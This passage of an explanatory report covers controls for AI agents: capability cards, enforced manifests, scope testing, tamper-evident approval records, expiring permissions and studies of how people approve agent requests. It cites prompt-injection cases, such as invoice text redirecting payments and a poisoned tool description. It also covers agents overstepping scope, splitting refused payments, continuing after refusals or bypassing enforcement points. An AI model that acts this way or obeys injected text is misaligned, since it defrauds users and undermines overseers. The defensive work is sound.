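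Some tools are also so general that naming them reveals little. A tool that runs any code the model writes can do almost anything, and Zhou accepts that a certificate can record such a tool without showing how the agent will use it. The verifier also needs an accurate report of the current tools. If an attacker controls the software that sends the report, the attacker could presumably send the old list.

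Frequent updates are probably the most practical difficulty. Zhou estimates that an agent with ten tools, each updated weekly, would need about 520 certificate operations a year, and calls this negligible because each takes a computer less than a tenth of a millisecond. But the scheme is supposed to require a person or organisation to authorise every change, and 520 authorisations a year are a lot to review. Zhou proposes letting certificates cover a range of tool versions and renew automatically. This saves work but lets some changes through unreviewed, which is how the drift arose.

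### Enforcing a manifest

A company can worry less about how a tool has changed if it limits what the tool can access. *AgentBound* (Bühler, Biagiola and colleagues, 2026) sets such limits for MCP servers, which often run on the user's own computer with all of the user's access. Each server gets a manifest, a short file that lists the kinds of access it needs, such as "read files" or "connect to the network", from a fixed vocabulary. The manifest is similar to the list of permissions a phone app needs.

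When the server first starts, the user turns these general permissions into specific ones by approving a particular folder or web address. The server then runs inside a container, a sealed-off environment that provides only what the user approved. If someone asks for a kind of access that the manifest doesn't list, the system stops. The system confines the server for as long as it runs rather than inspecting each tool call, so a tool that later changes its behaviour is still under the same limits. In one test, a server behaved normally at first, then changed its tool's description to misuse the agent, and the container blocked the attempt.

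A manifest also has to be accurate in the first place. Bühler and colleagues had language models write manifests for 296 popular servers from their code and documentation, and report 80.9% accuracy. That figure is based on only 21 manifests, of which the servers' developers accepted 17 and rejected 4. The team had sent developers 96 manifests, but 71 got no reply and 4 were still under discussion.

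In a more informative check, two of the authors wrote manifests by hand for 48 of the servers, and the automatic versions agreed with theirs on 96.5% of individual permissions. Much of that agreement was probably easy to reach, since few servers need a microphone or Bluetooth. 28 of the 48 manifests matched exactly. Most of the errors were missing permissions, which are safer than unnecessary ones because a server without a permission it needs will fail visibly, while an unnecessary permission can go unnoticed for years.

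The container added about 90 to 430 milliseconds to a server's start-up time, depending on the server and the computer. After that, it added an average of 0.6 milliseconds per operation on a Mac and 0.29 on a Linux machine. An operator would hardly notice either delay.

The system stopped all nine test attacks that tried to reach files, network addresses or commands outside the permitted ones. One tester, who understood what was happening, approved the permissions for these tests, so they don't show whether ordinary users would approve sensible permissions. The system failed against attacks that used only permitted access. In one, the description of a tool that tells the time got the agent to redirect cryptocurrency transfers, and the manifest did not forbid transfers.

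A manifest of this kind can stop the invoice agent's bank tool from reading the company's other files, but it can't allow a payment of 480 euros and block one of 4,800, because both go to the same bank by the same route. It also can't affect changes on the bank's computers. The company would still need an enforcement point that checks the amount and the supplier on each payment.

Neelou, Novikov and colleagues (2025), in *A2AS*, propose a related document called a behaviour certificate, which software loads with the agent and enforces while the agent runs. In one example, a fraudster hides text in an invoice telling an invoice-processing assistant to change the supplier's bank account. The certificate would limit the assistant to reading, which would prevent the fraud but also stop the assistant from scheduling payments. Neelou and colleagues report no tests and warn that a badly configured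 certificate can create "a false sense of security".

### Testing an agent against its card

The other approach is to give the agent requests and see whether it behaves as its card describes. Red Hat's *Auditing behavioral compliance* (2026) presents AgentTrust, an open-source tool that reads an agent's card and writes test requests from it. Some requests are clearly within the declared scope, some are clearly outside it, and some are near misses, which sound like the agent's job but aren't. For a weather agent whose card covers current conditions, a near miss would be a question about how much snow fell last winter.

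The invoice agent's scope includes paying a listed supplier's 480-euro invoice but not booking a flight. A request to get a refund from a supplier would be a good near miss, because it also involves invoices and money but the agent's card excludes it. Red Hat reports that agents overstep most often on near misses, but gives no figures.

AgentTrust uses a language model to rate each written answer from 0 to 1 for how well it stays within scope. If the company allows access to the agent's internal records, AgentTrust also checks which tools the agent used. The records matter because an agent might decline a request after already using a tool it never declared. A single use of an undeclared tool reduces the agent's whole score to zero, while using a declared tool on an out-of-scope request halves the score for that request.

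The records can also reveal an agent that does less than its card implies. The weather agent's card implies live data, but if the agent answers a question about Tokyo without looking anything up, the answer comes from the model's training, even though it may sound right.

This is the only one of these methods that compares a card directly with an agent's behaviour, but it is also the least tested. Red Hat doesn't report how many agents it tried or how often AgentTrust was right, and doesn't support it as a product. So far AgentTrust handles only single exchanges, whereas the invoice agent might go wrong over a long series of emails. Agents with dozens of tools are also hard to test, because a few test requests may never trigger the rarely used ones. Red Hat also acknowledges that a language model judging another may share its blind spots.

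Without access to the internal records, AgentTrust can examine only what the agent writes. The method also depends on how specific the card is. If the card's only entry is "handles payments", it is hard to write a near miss, because almost any request about money would seem to be in scope.

### How often there is a card to check

Many widely used agents have no public document of this kind. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026) covers 30 of the most capable and widely used agents, including chat, browser and business products. According to the AI Agent Index website, seven annotators filled in 45 fields for each agent, and a second person reviewed every entry. The annotators used only public information, such as product documentation, demonstrations and published papers.

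The AI Agent Index summary reports that developers had published an agent-specific system card for only 4 of the 30 agents. University of Cambridge's *Most AI bots lack basic safety disclosures, study finds* describes these cards as formal safety and evaluation documents that cover an agent's autonomy, behaviour and risks. Developers disclosed no internal safety results for 25 of the agents, and 23 had no third-party testing. Developers had published scores on capability tests for nine. The index's first edition, *The AI Agent Index* (Casper, Bailey and colleagues, 2025), found a similar imbalance, with developers generally giving ample information about what their agents could do and much less about safety.

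A developer writes a system card for a product and can't know what a particular company will permit, so the card doesn't fully meet an operator's need for a capability card. For example, the finance director sets the invoice agent's 500-euro limit, whichever model the agent uses. The index also can't show how many companies keep cards internally. But a company that builds on one of the other 26 agents has no agent-specific system card from the developer to draw on when it writes the descriptive half of its own card, and will probably have to do more testing itself.

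None of these studies measured how often published cards match the agents behind them. Guirao Aguilera and colleagues checked only the text, Bühler and colleagues checked manifests they had generated themselves, and the index recorded developers' disclosures but did not test the products. An outsider measuring accuracy would need access to each agent's tools and records, which few publishers are likely to give. A company could check its own agents by comparing each card's tool list with the live settings every week, and by rerunning its pre-release tests of the card's stated limits.

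## What an approval history must record

A capability card sets an agent's general limits, but the finance manager also decides on individual payments, and someone may want to check a decision months later. An approval history should therefore record the payment, who permitted it, what that person saw before deciding, and how long the permission lasted. An activity log might show only that the invoice agent paid a supplier 740 euros on a Tuesday afternoon.

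A log entry such as "Alice approved" is of limited use because it doesn't identify exactly what Alice approved or which version of the policy applied. *Guarded Commits* (Bindschaedler, Kossmann and colleagues, 2026) makes this point and proposes a system that checks approvals just before an irreversible action.

Agents have widened the gap between approving a change and making it. Previously, the person who approved a change to a company's software typically merged it with their own login, which tied the approval to the act. Now the agent may hold the login while the person reviews the change in a different program, and the change can go through even if nobody approved it.

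### How agents ask for approval

*Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem* (Wang, Li and Tian, 2026) surveyed 21 agent products as of April 2026 and found that 15 could pause to ask a person for a decision. The survey relied on public documentation, so it may have missed some features, and products may have changed since. The paper sorts approval requests by six properties.

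| Property | Forms in the survey | The invoice agent |
|---|---|---|
| What the person approves | A command, a batch of operations, a plan, changes to files, or wider access | A payment |
| Granularity (how much one decision covers) | One command, one use of a tool, a whole plan or a whole session | One payment |
| Trigger | Any action, leaving a restricted workspace, a high risk rating, a dangerous pattern, a user's own rule, or the agent's low confidence | More than 500 euros, an account not on record, or the daily limit |
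| Response options | Allow or refuse, sometimes with "always allow", editing or comments | Allow or refuse |
| Fatigue measures (ways to ask less often) | Remembered permissions, automatic approval in a restricted workspace, approval of whole plans or sessions, risk screening | A standing rule for small payments |
| Information shown | Anything from a bare "Allow this action?" to the full command, the risk or the exact changes | Invoice, supplier, amount and account |

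Agents usually ask the user to approve each action. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, does this in its default mode. Before editing a file, it shows the user a diff, a comparison of the old and new text. Devin, another coding agent, asks its user to approve a plan before it starts and to review the code when it has finished. OpenAI's Codex works without asking inside a sandbox, a restricted workspace, and asks when an operation would cross the sandbox's boundary.

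The form of the approval request limits what the history can prove later. If the finance manager approves each payment, the history can record the exact amount and account. If she approves a plan to "pay this week's paper suppliers", the history can only show that she agreed to the plan, and an auditor would also need a record linking each payment to that plan. Nobody approves individual actions inside a sandbox, so the history should show who set the sandbox's boundary and where it was.

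Wang and colleagues found that the most common permission requests tend to give the least information. Diffs and plans are fairly informative but come with less common kinds of request, while the everyday request is a one-line raw command. By default, ChatGPT's actions and Manus, a general-purpose agent, asked for permission with almost no context. A history of such requests can prove that someone clicked "allow", but not that they could have known what they were allowing.

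Measures to reduce approval fatigue also affect the history. According to Wang and colleagues, Anthropic reports that automatic approval inside a sandbox cut Claude Code's permission requests by 84%. RTBAS, an experimental system, asks only about actions that software rates as risky. In tests it prevented all targeted attacks with a 2% loss of usefulness, but none of the 21 products had adopted it. A history from such a system would have to include the risk ratings, because a low rating means that no one was asked to approve the action.

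### The fields of an adequate record

The invoice agent's request to pay 740 euros could leave this record. The details are invented.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Request | No. 212, from the invoice agent under card version 1.0 |
| Origin | Invoice 8841, received by email in the purchasing inbox |
| Exact action and arguments | Create payment: 740.00 euros, for invoice 8841 |
| Target | Account X, on record for this supplier |
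| Reason for asking | Amount above 500 euros |
| Approver | Finance manager, through her own login |
| Information displayed | Stored copy of the screen, with the invoice, the payment details and the agent's summary |
| Decision | Approved without changes |
| Time | Asked 14:05, decided 14:31, 3 November 2026 |
| Expiry | 18:00 the same day, or after one payment |
| Result | Bank accepted the payment at 14:32, with its reference number |

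Recording where an instruction came from is useful because invoices come from outsiders. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) recommends giving the software that decides on an action information about whether the instruction came from the person the agent works for or from something the agent read. If an email contains the words "pay this today into our new account", the manager ought to know that a stranger may have written them.

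Companies could easily neglect to record what the approver saw, because it takes up the most space and nobody needs it until there is a dispute. Bindschaedler and colleagues store a fixed copy of the evidence, along with the version of the software that displayed it, because the same data can look different on another screen. The copy can't include anything the approver learned elsewhere. If a manager phoned the supplier to check an account number, the history will show the call only if she adds a note.

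*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends that the approval screen show a plain summary of the action, how easy it is to undo, the agent's reasons and what happens if nobody responds. The record should keep both the summary and the action's actual arguments. An agent could summarize a payment to an account the company has never used as "routine payment to a regular supplier", and a reader would need both versions to see that the summary had misled the manager.

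It also matters which program wrote each entry. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (2026) describes a hypothetical case in which a policy requires a person's prior approval for every external email with an attachment. For one such email, the agent's log gives an approval number. An auditor checks the authorization server, which has its own record under that number of a user approving the same recipient and content, and the email gateway, which has a record of the delivery. With only the agent's log, the auditor couldn't tell a made-up approval number from a real one.

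The history must record the result in a separate entry because an approved action may not have happened. *A Governance-Aware Large Language Model Orchestrated Agentic Digital Twin* (2026) describes an electricity control room assistant that records the use of an approval and the completion of the action as two events. If the bank's system failed at 14:32, the history would show an approved payment with no result. Bindschaedler and colleagues let the software try again with a reference number derived from the approval record. A bank that supports such references can recognise the repeat and avoid paying twice.

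Recording all this detail reduces privacy, since stored screens may contain bank details and personal messages. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) recommends keeping records as small as their purpose allows and giving each kind of reader a different view. An auditor may need the policy version and a list of what the agent's login lets it access, while the finance manager mostly needs the consequential steps and the current state.

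### Refusals, timeouts and standing rules

A list of approvals alone omits much of what an operator or auditor needs. Suppose the manager refuses the 740-euro payment and the agent then proposes two payments of 370 euros to the same account. Someone who saw only the approvals and payments might not notice anything odd. In the design from *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, software records every decision at the enforcement point, whether or not the action goes ahead.

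An approval history should also record the reason for a refusal. In *Agent-First Tool API* (2026), the agent receives the approver's reason along with the refusal. "Wrong amount" and "we no longer use this supplier" call for different next steps, and without a reason the agent might submit the same request again.

The history should record a timeout separately from a refusal, because nobody made a decision. An entry might read "expired at 18:00, no decision". Several of these in a row would suggest that the finance manager is away and her deputy hasn't taken over, which the company would probably want to know before its suppliers complain. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* recommends that the agent pause rather than proceed when a request goes unanswered. *Agent-First Tool API* lets the agent continue with other tasks while one request waits.

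The history should also include the small payments that the standing rule allows, along with the rule, its version and who set it. The entry for a 480-euro payment might read "allowed by the small-payments rule, card version 1.0, set by the finance director on 1 October 2026", but it shouldn't read "approved by the finance manager".

Bindschaedler and colleagues require each automatic rule to state which cases it covers, what software checks in those cases, what remains unchecked and how to reverse the rule. They applied several review policies to old translation records and compared the results with people's original decisions. One policy disagreed with those decisions more often, and because each record named the rule behind it, they could trace the added disagreement to a single rule that skipped review.

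The system can also reuse a person's earlier decision when the same case comes up again. The policy version and relevant details must match, and the original reviewer must still be entitled to decide, so a finance manager's old approvals can't authorise payments after she leaves the company. The software then writes a new record that points to the original decision. It can't base one reused decision on another.

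### Tying an approval to one payment

Even a complete record does little good if the agent can get approval for one payment and then make another. Software can prevent this with a digest, which is the same kind of hash that Zhou uses to detect changed tools. For the 740-euro payment, it would work as follows:

1. The agent proposes the payment. The approval software writes its details in a fixed order: pay, 740.00 euros, account X, invoice 8841.
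2. The software computes a digest of this text and shows the finance manager the same details.
3. She approves. The software stores the digest with her identity, the time and the expiry.
4. When the payment is about to go to the bank, the enforcement point computes a digest of the payment as it now stands.
5. It releases the payment if the two digests match, the approval hasn't expired and nobody has used it before. Otherwise it refuses.

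In symbols, the enforcement point releases payment *p* at time *t* only if

*H*(*p*) = *H*(*p*_approved), *t* < *t*_expiry, and the approval is unused.

Suppose a fraudulent email leads the agent to replace account X with account Y after the approval. The new text gives a different digest, so the enforcement point blocks the action, and the agent must submit a new request that shows account Y. A change from 740 to 741 euros would have the same effect.

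Checking that an approval hasn't already been used prevents an agent from paying the same invoice twice. The control-room assistant does this with a token, a piece of data that authorises one use. Each token applies to one user, session, tool and set of arguments. If two copies of the software try to use the same token at once, only one succeeds. *Agent-First Tool API* keeps the arguments fixed in a simpler way. It stores the whole request when the agent makes it and runs the stored version after approval, so the agent cannot alter it.

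Bindschaedler and colleagues also handle approvals that change the request. If the company let the manager correct 740 euros to 704, the record would contain digests of the original payment, her correction and the corrected payment, and only the corrected payment could go out. Their system checks that the policy version hasn't changed since the process began and that the agent's route included the required approval.

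The agent must have no other way to reach the bank, or it could avoid the check. In their design, only the enforcement point holds the login for the irreversible action. The researchers note that coding agents such as Claude Code and Cursor typically run commands with the user's own login within reach, so they could bypass such a system. The digest also can't correct a bad decision. If account X already belonged to a fraudster when the manager approved the payment, the two digests would match and the payment would go through.

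The evidence for this design comes only from old data and invented workflows. Bindschaedler and colleagues reconstructed records from 271,035 past cases of code review, translation and writing assistance, and their software reproduced the stored digests wherever the data included them. In a separate test on invented workflows, it rejected every kind of faulty plan they had inserted, such as one with a missing approval. They didn't compare the system with one in use at a company, so the results show that software can build and check such records, but not that it prevents more mistakes than companies' existing methods.

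### When the same action has many forms

A digest of exact text works well for payments, which have a few well-defined fields, but less well for coding agents, which can write the same command in many ways or wrap it inside another command. Each version gives a different digest, so the agent may need a new approval for an action someone already allowed. More seriously, a rule that requires approval for one wording may miss another wording with the same effect.

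Zexun Wang (2026), in *CAVA*, proposes converting every action into a standard form first. CAVA stands for Canonical Action Verification and Attestation, and it describes an action *a* with nine entries:

*C*(*a*) = (*v*, *r*, *e*, *o*, *k*, *S*, *τ*, *u*, *m*)

These are the version of the format, the environment in which the agent runs, the tool, the operation, the risk category, the systems affected, whether the action is reversible, the target, and some further data from the software that captured the action. CAVA writes selected entries in a fixed order and hashes them to get a fingerprint:

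*F*(*a*) = *H*(canon(*C*(*a*)))

The approval then applies to the fingerprint instead of the original wording. If the invoice agent could pay through the bank's programming interface or by filling in a web form, both methods could produce the same fingerprint.

Two versions of the same action won't match if the fingerprint includes too much, and different actions will match if it leaves out something important. CAVA's reference list has no separate entry for an amount, so a company using it for payments would have to make sure the fingerprint includes the amount. Otherwise an approval for 740 euros could also cover a payment of 7,400 euros.

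An approval under this scheme covers one action for a limited time. It must lapse, or require a new decision, if the target, the policy, the agent's identity or the session changes. If the software can observe an agent but can't block it, the record should show this so that nobody mistakes a log entry for enforcement.

Zexun Wang tested CAVA on 96 scenarios, expanded into 384 variants, and reports that it gave an action the same identity when it was rewritten in different forms. Two simple alternatives, matching the full text and matching the first word, failed when one command was inside another, but these are weak baselines. Wang's company sells a product built on CAVA and withheld the parts that convert real customers' actions, which are probably the hardest to get right.

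### Hash-linked logs

The approval history itself can also change after the event. Someone who wanted to hide a mistake might alter the amount in an old entry, or replace the name of the approver. A hash-linked log makes this visible by including the hash of the previous entry in each new one. If *r*_n is the content of entry *n*, its hash is

*h*_n = *H*(*r*_n, *h*_(n−1))

Suppose someone changes entry 212 from 740 to 470 euros. Its hash changes, so it no longer matches the hash stored in entry 213. To hide this, they would have to recompute the hash of entry 213, then 214, and so on to the end of the log. A company that controls the whole log could do so in seconds, so it should regularly give the latest hash to someone outside, such as its auditor. A rewritten log would end in a different hash from the one the auditor holds.

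This method can't reveal an action that was never logged. If an engineer used the agent's bank login to make a payment directly, entries 212 and 213 would still link correctly, because there was never an entry between them. The company could find the missing payment by comparing the log with its bank statement. Not every action has an independent record like this, so a company should log actions at points an agent can't avoid.

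*Agent Accountability* (Mih, Sato and colleagues, 2026) describes similar limits for records that a company files with an outside register, called a transparency service. Filing proves that a signed claim existed at a certain time, but it doesn't prove that the claim was true, that the company filed every record it should have, or that no contradictory record exists elsewhere.

### The 2026 internet draft

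*Agent Accountability* is a draft submitted to the IETF. It separates four questions that a single log entry tends to run together.

| Label in the draft | Question | Evidence for the 740-euro payment |
|---|---|---|
| CAN | Was the agent permitted to act? | The card, which allows this payment if the finance manager approves it |
| WHO | Which person authorised this exact action? | The finance manager's approval of 740 euros to account X |
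| WHAT | What did the agent actually do? | The payment request that went out, and the bank's reply |
| AUDIT | Did the controls work correctly? | The enforcement point's record that it checked the approval before releasing the payment |

If the manager approved the payment but the enforcement point was switched off at the time, the company would have good answers to the first three questions and a bad one to the fourth. The payment might still be correct, but only by luck, so an auditor would want to check the other payments from that afternoon.

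The draft lets separate organisations supply the four kinds of evidence. Each piece can refer to the same action by a shared digest, and a reader can verify each one without trusting whoever produced the others. Mih and colleagues warn that programs must agree on exactly what goes into the digest. For example, the raw 32 bytes of a common type of hash and the same hash written as 64 characters are different data, so software that confuses them will fail to match two records of one payment. A signed cross-reference can connect records in incompatible formats.

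Not every company needs this. The IETF's *EP Architecture* (2026), a July draft, addresses cases in which an auditor or business partner can't rely on the company that runs the agent. It accepts that ordinary logging can be enough within one trusted organisation that doesn't need to give outsiders independent proof. The invoice company could probably manage with its own approval software and an occasional check against the bank statement. It would need more if suppliers or insurers disputed its records, or if the law required it to keep certain logs.

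None of these drafts is a standard. *Agent Accountability* is an individual proposal dated 16 August 2026 and expires on 17 February 2027 unless someone replaces it. It defers to *Agent Auditing Architecture* (2026), which describes how to combine records from different systems into one trail that outsiders can verify. The IETF lists that proposal as an individual draft also, last updated on 7 September 2026 and due to expire on 11 March 2027.

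*Agent Use of Delegation and Interaction Traceability (AUDIT)* (Kühlewind, 2026) is a May 2026 request for an IETF session on how to trace the actions of agents that work across several services. The IETF declined it on 6 July. Flanagan confirms that a session of the same name took place at the IETF's November meeting in San Francisco, but no decision from it is known. It was a "birds of a feather" (BoF) session, where participants discuss whether to take up new work. A show of hands there wouldn't settle the matter, because such votes are non-binding until participants confirm the result on a mailing list, according to the IETF's *Minutes — Agent Communication Protocols (agentproto) BoF* (2026), from a similar session in July.

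### Permissions that outlast their task

An approval for one payment ends when the agent makes that payment, but other permissions can remain long after anyone needs them. Suppose the finance manager's software had an "always allow" button and she clicked it for a supplier with a large order in November. If the order ends in December and nobody removes the permission, the agent can still pay that supplier in March without asking.

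In the products that Wang and colleagues surveyed, "always allow" was the most common way to reduce approval requests. In most of them, permissions could grow during a session but not shrink. Cursor's administrator policy and OpenClaw were among the few exceptions. The survey found little or nothing that showed users how far an agent's permissions had grown, so a user might have to remember every earlier click to know what the agent could now do.

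Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *Lingering Authority*, presents a system called PORTICO that withdraws a permission when the subtask that needed it is over. In one example, a coding agent has to add a time limit to one file and then carry the change over to a second file:

1. At the start, the agent can use only the first file and its test.
2. The agent asks to read some packaging notes. PORTICO refuses, because the task's written rules never allow it.
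3. The agent asks for the second file. The rules allow this when needed, so PORTICO issues a temporary handle, a reference that works only for that file and that part of the task.
4. The agent reads and edits the second file, and the tests pass.
5. PORTICO takes the passing tests as the signal to withdraw the handle. If the agent tries to use it again, PORTICO refuses.

Formally, if PORTICO processes the end of the subtask before step *c*, and *V*_t is the set of permissions the agent can use at step *t*, then a temporary permission *α* must satisfy

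*α* ∉ *V*_t for all *t* ≥ *c*

The agent may still remember the file's name, but it can't use the file without a new permission. It also can't restore the old permission by writing that it needs more time. PORTICO requires a new event from a trusted source, such as a person's approval or the start of a new subtask.

Santos-Grueiro compared PORTICO with a version that issued the same permissions but never withdrew them. PORTICO refused all ten attempts to reuse a permission after its subtask had ended, and the other version allowed all ten. The two designs nearly guarantee that difference. The more informative result is that both versions completed the tasks equally well, so withdrawing permissions didn't interfere with legitimate work. However, the tests were small, and the results depend on every action passing through PORTICO and on its list of tools correctly describing what each one can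 do.

Setting an end date is simpler than detecting when a subtask ends, and it suits the invoice agent's card, which expires on 31 March 2027. But a date is a guess at how long the agent will need a permission. If the manager let the agent read a contract to settle a disputed invoice, she might allow a week for a dispute that ended the same afternoon. It would be better for the permission to end when she marks the dispute as settled or after a week, whichever comes first. The history should record which happened and when, so that a later reader doesn't think the permission is still in force.

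Withdrawing a permission can't undo an action that has already taken effect, and it may come too late to stop one that the enforcement point has already checked. When an agent can do several things at once, Santos-Grueiro therefore wants software to recheck the permission immediately before each action takes effect, much as OWASP recommends.

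## How well people decide when an agent asks for approval

A complete approval history can prove that the finance manager saw a payment of 740 euros and approved it, but not that she was right to approve it. To measure how often people decide wrongly, researchers need to know which requests should have been refused, and in ordinary use nobody labels them. The most direct evidence comes from an experiment whose designer planted the unwanted requests.

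### Eighteen actions, seven of them overreach

In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 113 people, none of whom worked in the software industry, supervise a simulated assistant through one day of email, travel and errands. The assistant proposed 18 actions. Eleven were necessary for what the user had asked for, such as booking a 35-dollar ride to the airport. The other seven were overreach, meaning that they went beyond the task: calling the airport to confirm the flight, adding 12 dollars of travel insurance, buying a 25-dollar lounge pass, permanently deleting an old work timesheet, reading bank transactions, reading private messages, and posting publicly that the user was travelling.

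One group of participants allowed or refused every action. In another group, a language model had already compared each action with the user's task. Eight actions ran automatically, and the participant decided on the other ten. The last group set rules before the day began, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting something, and accessing private information. Under an "ask" rule, the participant decided each time. Five actions fell outside these kinds and ran automatically. Everyone saw the same plain description of an action, including any amount or recipient.

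| | Approving every action | Screening by a model | Rules written in advance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 34 | 44 | 35 |
| Overreach blocked | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |
| Requests per person | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Time spent, including writing rules | 142 seconds | 120 seconds | 129 seconds |

People asked to approve every action still let two in five overreach actions through. After adjusting for the order and type of action, Yan estimates that people with rules blocked 20.1 percentage points less overreach than that group (95% confidence interval 8.1 to 32.1). They also blocked 14.5 points less than the group with model screening, but that difference was no longer statistically reliable after correcting for multiple comparisons.

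In the group where a model screened the agent's actions, overreach got through because participants approved it. The model let only necessary actions run without approval and flagged ten others, including all seven overreach actions. Participants approved 46% of the overreach actions. The other three flagged actions were necessary, including the ride to the airport, so automatically blocking everything the model flagged would not have been a good solution.

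### Why the written rules protected least

The 35 participants mostly used rules written in advance to postpone decisions, although such rules ought to help because people can think about them before an agent is waiting for an answer. Of their 140 rules, 114 were set to "ask", 16 to "never" and 10 to "allow". The group faced 245 overreach actions.

| Rule that applied | Overreach actions | Went ahead | Blocked |
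|---|---|---|---|
| Ask | 199 | 133 | 66 |
| Allow | 15 | 15 | 0 |
| Never | 31 | 0 | 31 |
| Total | 245 | 148 | 97 |

An auditor reading these participants' approval histories would find that a person had approved 133 of the 148 overreach actions that went ahead. The software had applied the rules correctly in those cases.

They also said yes more often than the other groups did. Participants approved 67% of the overreach requests that their "ask" rules produced, while people who were asked to approve every action allowed 40% of the same seven actions. Selection could explain part of this gap, but not all of it. Someone who chose "never" for private information received no request to read messages, so those requests went to more permissive participants. But even if participants would have refused all 46 actions that their rules settled automatically, the group would have approved 133 of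 245, or 54%, which is still more than 40%.

Yan did not collect participants' reasons, so the cause is unknown. People may feel that a request is safer once they have told the software how to handle that kind of action. Some participants departed from the views they had given when asked about similar cases before the simulated day. In 56 instances, an "ask" rule produced a request for something the participant had said the assistant should never do, and participants approved 24 of those requests.

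The breadth of the categories probably encouraged people to choose "ask", but it can't be the whole explanation. A rule of "never spend money" would have blocked the necessary ride to the airport along with the insurance and the lounge pass, and participants' "never" rules blocked 11 necessary actions. But both private-information actions were overreach, so "never" would not have blocked anything necessary in that category, and 23 of the 35 participants still chose "ask". They could not have known that both actions would be overreach when they wrote the rule, so keeping the choice open was fairly reasonable.

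Yan argues that "ask" looks like a cautious middle option but protects the user only if they later refuse the request. A permission screen could make this clearer with examples of the requests an "ask" rule would produce. The invoice agent's rules are narrower than those in the experiment because they specify an amount and a bank account. They fully determine how small payments are handled, but every payment above 500 euros still depends on the finance manager's decision at the time.

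Participants didn't notice the weaker protection. Afterwards they rated how much effort the process took, how unsure they felt, how much control they had, how well they understood their decisions, and whether they would use the system. None of these ratings differed reliably between the group with rules and either of the other groups. A company would therefore learn little about how much overreach its operators were approving by asking them whether they felt in control.

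The rules didn't clearly save time either. They cut requests from 18 to about 11, but writing them took time, and the estimated saving of 13 seconds could easily have been zero. The saving would probably grow over many days, since people would write the rules only once.

### How far the experiment can be trusted

An action that counts as overreach in this study may still be harmless. A traveller may be glad to have the insurance, and approving it gives the assistant authority it lacked before. The call to the airport is the most doubtful example of overreach, since 88% of the people asked to approve every action allowed it. Excluding it leaves six actions and lowers the approval rate to 32% for people asked to approve every action, 40% for those with model screening and 61% for requests under "ask" rules, but the order of the groups stays the same.

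The study was also a simulation of one scripted day, with no real money or messages. Participants received 10 dollars and took about 11 minutes. People might refuse more often if the bank account were their own, or less often after months of using a helpful assistant. Yan is the sole author, and other researchers have not yet repeated the experiment with this design.

The software first assigned people to the three groups at random, but Yan then recruited more people for the group with rules alone. Among the 94 people from the random stage, that group blocked 25.0 points less overreach than the people who approved everything. The result therefore doesn't depend on the later recruits, but only 16 of the 94 had written rules, and the interval was wide, from 9.8 to 40.2 points. The three systems also differed in several ways, so the experiment can't show the effect of changing only one feature.

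In a real product, software would also have to work out which rule applies to each tool. The experiment avoided this problem by using fixed categories that Yan had checked. In a separate test, a language model sorted 120 tools by their names and descriptions. "Never" rules based on its labels let through 14% of the tools they should have blocked. Sending uncertain cases to a person reduced this to 11%, but increased unnecessary interruptions from 4% to 7%.

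### What a 93% approval rate can prove

Companies can easily count how often people approve requests. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, cite Anthropic's figure that Claude Code users approve 93% of permission requests. That percentage alone can't prove that these users click without reading, though some surely do.

Suppose an agent makes 1,000 requests, of which 20 are harmful, and a person refuses 70. A careful and a careless reviewer could both produce these totals.

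| | Careful reviewer | Careless reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests refused | 20 | 0 |
| Harmless requests refused | 50 | 70 |
| Harmful requests approved | 0 | 20 |
| Harmless requests approved | 930 | 910 |
| Approval rate | 93% | 93% |

Someone who refused 70 of the 1,000 requests at random would catch 1.4 of the 20 harmful ones on average. A perfect reviewer would approve 98%, so even the careful reviewer, at 93%, would be refusing at least 50 harmless requests. Unless more than 70 of the 1,000 requests were harmful, the approval rate alone can't prove that any harmful ones got through, because 70 refusals could have covered them all.

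A lower approval rate isn't reassuring by itself either. In Yan's experiment, the people who decided on every action approved about 73%, well below 93%, but they still allowed two in five overreach actions. Their rate was lower partly because overreach made up seven of the 18 actions, presumably a much larger share than most users of coding agents encounter.

A company could test its operators by adding requests it knows to be wrong and counting how many they refuse. The invoice company might show the finance manager a fake invoice with an altered bank account. The enforcement point would have to block the payment even if she approved it.

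### What software practitioners say they do

Salerno and colleagues interviewed 18 people who use AI agents in software work and then surveyed 115 others, 107 of whom answered the questions about permissions. Of those 107, 47.7% said they read requests carefully, 33.6% said they skim them, and 20.6% said they approve by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. These answers are self-reported, so people are probably less careful than they say. In another part of the survey, 70.1% reported paying close attention to permissions, which is hard to reconcile with fewer than half reading the requests carefully.

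The interviews suggest several reasons why people pay little attention to approval requests. One participant called checking every request "exhausting". Another said an agent stops saving time if its user has to click every ten seconds. A third worried about permissions at first but stopped caring after many similar requests. Rushing to meet deadlines also often led one participant to approve requests without much thought.

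But people don't give every request the same attention. In the survey, 76.6% said they look more closely at requests to write, delete or gain higher privileges, and 63.6% said the same of unexpected requests. Almost everyone (98.1%) was more willing to grant read-only access. Most said they would never let an agent use sensitive data (61.7%) or take administrator control of a computer (56.1%). An approval rate that combines all requests would hide these differences, and someone who clicks quickly through harmless requests may still stop at a dangerous one.

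People may also misjudge which requests are dangerous. A request to read a file looks minor, but the file could contain a password. They judge a request partly by whether it fits the task, which is hard to tell if they don't understand the command. One participant approved an action and then saw the agent do something different from what they expected.

Refusals can also be unclear. One participant refused several requests from Codex, which then stopped asking but carried on with the work. The participant couldn't tell whether its new method respected the refusals. Salerno and colleagues suggest that software should let people refuse either one action or a whole approach. "Don't pay this amount" would still let the invoice agent propose a corrected payment, whereas "don't pay this supplier" would also rule out splitting the payment in two.

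The sample came from professional contacts, social media and online communities, so it may overrepresent people with strong opinions about agents. The study shows how these practitioners explain their decisions, but it didn't record the decisions themselves.

### Approvals in cases where files were damaged

Public reports of agents misusing files offer some evidence from real use. In *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026) analysed 290 such reports published between February 2024 and March 2026. Of these, 158 described confirmed harm, 49 demonstrated an attack, and 83 described a weakness not yet shown to cause harm.

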